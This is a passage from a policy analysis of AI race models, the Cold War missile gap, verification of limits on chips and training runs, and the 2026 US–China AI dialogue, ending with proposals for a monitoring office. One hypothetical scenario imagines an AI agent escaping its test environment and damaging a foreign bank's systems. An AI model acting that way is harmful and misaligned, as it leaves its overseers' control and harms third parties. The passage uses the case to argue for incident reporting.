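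### The assumptions behind the result

Some of the model's simplifications matter much more than others:

- The highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide the whole race.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster.
- A disaster is equally bad for everyone.
- Public information is always true.
- Teams cannot improve their capabilities, drop out or make agreements.
- Every step towards safety costs the same amount of speed.

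The last assumption is doubtful for commercial AI, since a company that makes its model more reliable may also make it easier to sell. Relaxing that assumption would weaken the pressure to cut corners, whatever the teams knew. The ban on agreements also removes one of the main uses of information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow, and point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust this requires.

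For a government office, the most important assumption is that the information is true. If the real gap is 0.4 but the leader believes an alarming report that it is 0.1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 instead of 0.8 and accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster, even though it is further ahead than it thinks. The original model does not cover this case, which critics of the race argument fear most.

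### When luck decides the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model of two states, each state's performance $k$ is again its capability minus its safety, but a lead only improves the odds:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-m(k_A-k_B)\right)}$$

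Here $m$ is decisiveness, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A lead of 0.1 gives state A a 52 percent chance of winning when $m$ is 1, about 65 percent when $m$ is 6 and 99 percent when $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Skipping precautions helps little when luck plays a large part. A leader with a close rival can then take precautions without losing much of its chance of winning, and a laggard that learns it is far behind tends to give up rather than take risks. In the researchers' simulation with enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private until $m$ reached about 6. Above that, the danger from close finishes outweighed the benefit of discouraging weak laggards.

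A decisiveness of 6 is already high. If one of two equally capable states took full precautions and the other took half, the less careful one would win about 95 percent of the time. Few real technologies give carelessness that large an advantage for long, so the result is fairly encouraging for a monitoring body. But decisiveness can rise during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the race became faster and more secretive.

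AI could follow the same course. While nobody knows which research will pay off, publishing comparisons should make the race safer. If AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months might decide the race, and a report that the two countries were evenly matched could be dangerous.

In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster. When both sides run risky tests, each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so both take fewer. Letting either side cause a disaster is more realistic for AI, because a Chinese or American system could do serious harm without being the best. This raises the risk whether or not capabilities are public, so it is a reason for caution about the race more than about monitoring.

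### What newer studies add

Governments may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier moves. Although the players were ordinary participants, the result casts doubt on the idea that laggards calmly give up. An American report claiming a large lead would also be read in Beijing, and might encourage Chinese developers to take more risks.

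Whether a laggard takes more risk probably depends on how hostile the rivals are. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work in this line found that a larger gap is safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. Publishing the same estimate of the gap could therefore be harmless in a year of friendly summits and risky during a crisis over Taiwan.

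The experiment also suggests that a monitoring body should measure precautions as well as capabilities, since players who respond to an opponent's past choices can respond to careful ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to do this. It disputes the view, common among advocates of racing, that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes the rival more likely to race. A government that would rather hold back when its rival does needs to know whether the rival is holding back, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma that knowledge would not change its choice.

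*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result from the economists Fudenberg and Koh, who studied two companies that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. The companies found it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities were hidden. Secrecy may be safer in a single close race, as the 2013 model suggests, but it makes long-term cooperation between rivals harder.

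### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped that if the United States believed it was far behind, it would avoid an arms build-up and make concessions in foreign policy.

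The Soviet boast about missiles backfired by alarming Americans. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The air force operated most of America's long-range nuclear weapons, so it gained from a high estimate. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Democrats in Congress accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign.

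Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force. But the photographs covered only part of the country, and he could not publish them without revealing the flights, which he wanted to keep secret. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2.

Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union led in missiles. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles that year and the United States had 40.

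They use this as an example of a large gap made dangerous by secrecy. The United States raced because it believed it was behind. The Soviet Union might have avoided that by giving credible evidence of its real strength, though Khrushchev would have had to admit a weakness he was trying to hide. This explains the start of the American build-up well but the rest poorly. By the researchers' own figures, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so over 95 percent of the build-up came after it had corrected its estimate of Soviet strength.

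The government had ordered some of those missiles before it learned the truth. Kennedy had also campaigned on the missile gap. In February 1961, a few weeks after taking office, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House quickly played down his remark. Kennedy expanded the missile programmes that spring. Air Force commanders wanted far more missiles than they got, and McNamara settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles partly as a compromise with them and with Congress.

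The correction also had a drawback. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had a much stronger nuclear force than the Soviet Union. Many historians think this public exposure was one of Khrushchev's reasons for secretly sending missiles to Cuba the following year. As in the 2026 experiment, the side that was publicly behind took a larger risk.

Neither model fits the missile gap exactly, because both are about the precautions states take while developing a new technology, and much of the build-up consisted of producing more missiles of types already developed. The missile gap is still good evidence that inflated estimates speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence that accurate estimates slow one down, at least after governments have committed money.

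### What an agreement would need

The same satellites later made arms control possible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Checking that the other party is keeping an agreement is called verification. Missile silos were well suited to verification because they were large, stayed in one place and had no civilian use.

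Chips are harder to count. To check a limit on advanced chips, inspectors would need a list of each country's large data centres, sales records from the manufacturers and the right to compare serial numbers on site. They would also need a reliable figure for how many working chips China itself makes.

A limit on the size of training runs would be partly visible from outside. Suppose an agreement required governments to declare any run of more than $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ operations a second and might average 30 percent of that during training, so

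$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.3\times10^{15}} \approx 3.3\times10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds}$$

or about 39,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw nearly 60 megawatts, as much as a small city. A satellite or an electricity company could find a building like that, but could not tell whether it was training a model.

To check a company's declaration about how it trained a model, inspectors would need access to the machines' records. Researchers have proposed chips that save occasional snapshots of the model during training, so that an inspector could repeat a small part of the calculation and see whether it matched the declaration. The snapshots would contain the company's most valuable secrets, so both governments would have to trust whoever held them. The method would also miss a company that split its training between many sites or used distillation to get a strong model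 with less computation.

Inspectors must also discover cheating before the offender benefits from it. If they took six months to notice the 100-day run described above, the offender would already have had the model for almost three months. The earlier estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, a gap large enough for several such runs.

Governments could instead limit what models can do, for example by agreeing not to release models that pass a certain test of hacking skill. CAISI already runs such tests, but checking a rival's compliance would mean testing its unreleased models or trusting its evaluators. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

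Rivals do not always need equal strength to reach an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as countries without nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. When the rewards for leading are high, the bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the rivals. Negotiators would therefore need to measure the gap to know whether to try, even before anyone began to verify compliance.

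### The verification money in the House draft

In the spring of 2026 the House Appropriations Committee drafted a fiscal 2027 State Department bill that would fund an initiative on "verification frameworks related to advanced AI development by foreign adversaries", according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*. The initiative would lead to "verification approaches for potential international agreements".

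The draft would also require the State Department to report on China's AI within 180 days. The report would compare Chinese and American progress, especially towards AI that does research and improves itself without human help, where a small lead could be most decisive according to the models. It would also compare the two countries' approaches to AI safety, which brings it closer to measuring a rival's precautions than most of the other reporting proposals.

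The draft describes verification as something done to adversaries, but China would accept inspections only if it could inspect American companies in return. A useful programme would therefore also study what American laboratories could safely show foreign inspectors. It might find that the laboratories would refuse inspections, which negotiators should know before proposing any.

The draft's language still had no legal force in early December 2026 because Congress was negotiating over spending. A stopgap would probably delay the initiative until at least spring 2027, and the new Congress would have to keep it in the final bill.

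### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments are already talking. Their previous official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly, partly because the delegations did not match. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign-policy officials. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had not held such talks for more than two years.

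*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side when the talks began. They took place during trade consultations, and the Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations gives AI the attention of senior officials, but it also encourages them to trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs or chips. The Treasury also has no equivalent of CAISI's model testers.

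On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

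Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and damaged a Chinese bank's systems. Beijing would want to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack. The White House could tell Beijing directly that it was an accident, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that without technical evidence, such as records of what the agent did and when the company lost control. Someone in the US government would need the skill and legal access to get those records within hours.

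Bessent set out wider aims in a November speech. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. Agreeing on how to test models would be a modest but useful start, because neither side can verify a limit on models' hacking skill until they agree how to measure it.

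Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its limits on renting advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

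The main AI result of the meeting between Trump and Xi was an understanding that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it on television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included it. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, how anyone would monitor compliance.

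This promise would be very hard to verify. An observer who saw a drone strike could not tell whether an officer had chosen the target or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds. The governments could still exchange written definitions, describe how their commanders give approval and agree to share records after an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. Agreed definitions would help prevent that even if neither side could inspect the other.

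Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the trade truce would run until 10 January 2027. A binding agreement on AI looks unlikely soon, because Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead.

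Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement creates "a channel rather than a process". That is a good argument for a monitoring body, and it does not depend on beating China. *Proposing a "Board of Technology" to Manage U.S.-China AI Tech Competition*, by Triolo and Qian of the same institute, goes further and calls for a permanent board set up with the Chinese side. The board would assess technologies jointly, hold regular talks between experts and review export controls. Joint assessments could help, but Congress is unlikely to accept a Chinese role in reviewing American controls, so the board would have a better chance if it did not review them.

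### Designing a monitor that does not inflame the rivalry

A monitoring body should publish a range for Huawei's chip output and say how likely each part of the range is. A range by itself would not have prevented the belief in a missile gap, because politicians could have quoted the highest figure. An estimate such as "probably fewer than 50 missiles, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 200" is harder to misuse. The body should also publish its past errors. Even the corrected estimate of September 1961, 10 to 25 launchers, was too high, and a public record of such errors would help readers judge how far to trust the next estimate.

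The office could separate measurement from advocacy and still use figures from interested parties, such as the Air Force or Nvidia, as long as it named its sources and published the disagreements. On 20 November Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He may be right, but he was defending the administration's chip policy at the time. An independent published estimate would let Congress check a remark like that the same day.

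The monitoring office's main findings should be unclassified, because secret evidence could not correct the public argument in 1960. The office can protect its sources by publishing its conclusions and withholding the underlying evidence, such as photographs. Publishing carries some risk if the two countries are nearly level and the race has become decisive. But releasing only reassuring results would not avoid that risk for long, because readers would soon take silence as a sign that the gap had closed. The fixed yearly publication date that would protect chip estimates from lobbying would also prevent this selective publishing.

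To reduce the danger of a close result, monitoring bodies should report on safety precautions as well as scores. If a body found that China had nearly caught up in hacking skill, it should also explain how Chinese developers test their models and limit misuse. If it found that they were testing carefully, an American company would have less reason to skip its own tests. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. Regular reports on both countries' precautions would partly offset that.

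Finally, the office should be legally required to report when a rival is further behind than it had feared. Companies and armed services spread the news that a rival is ahead because they can use it to ask for money, but fewer people promote a reassuring correction, as McNamara found. Congress could require the office to notify it within 30 days of cutting an important estimate by a quarter or more, and to publish the change as prominently as the original figure.

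The notice should also list the programmes that officials had justified with the old estimate. Congress could then require a new vote on each programme's funding if the estimate proves much too high. Such a rule in 1961 might not have stopped the missile build-up, but Kennedy would have had to defend it without citing a missile gap.
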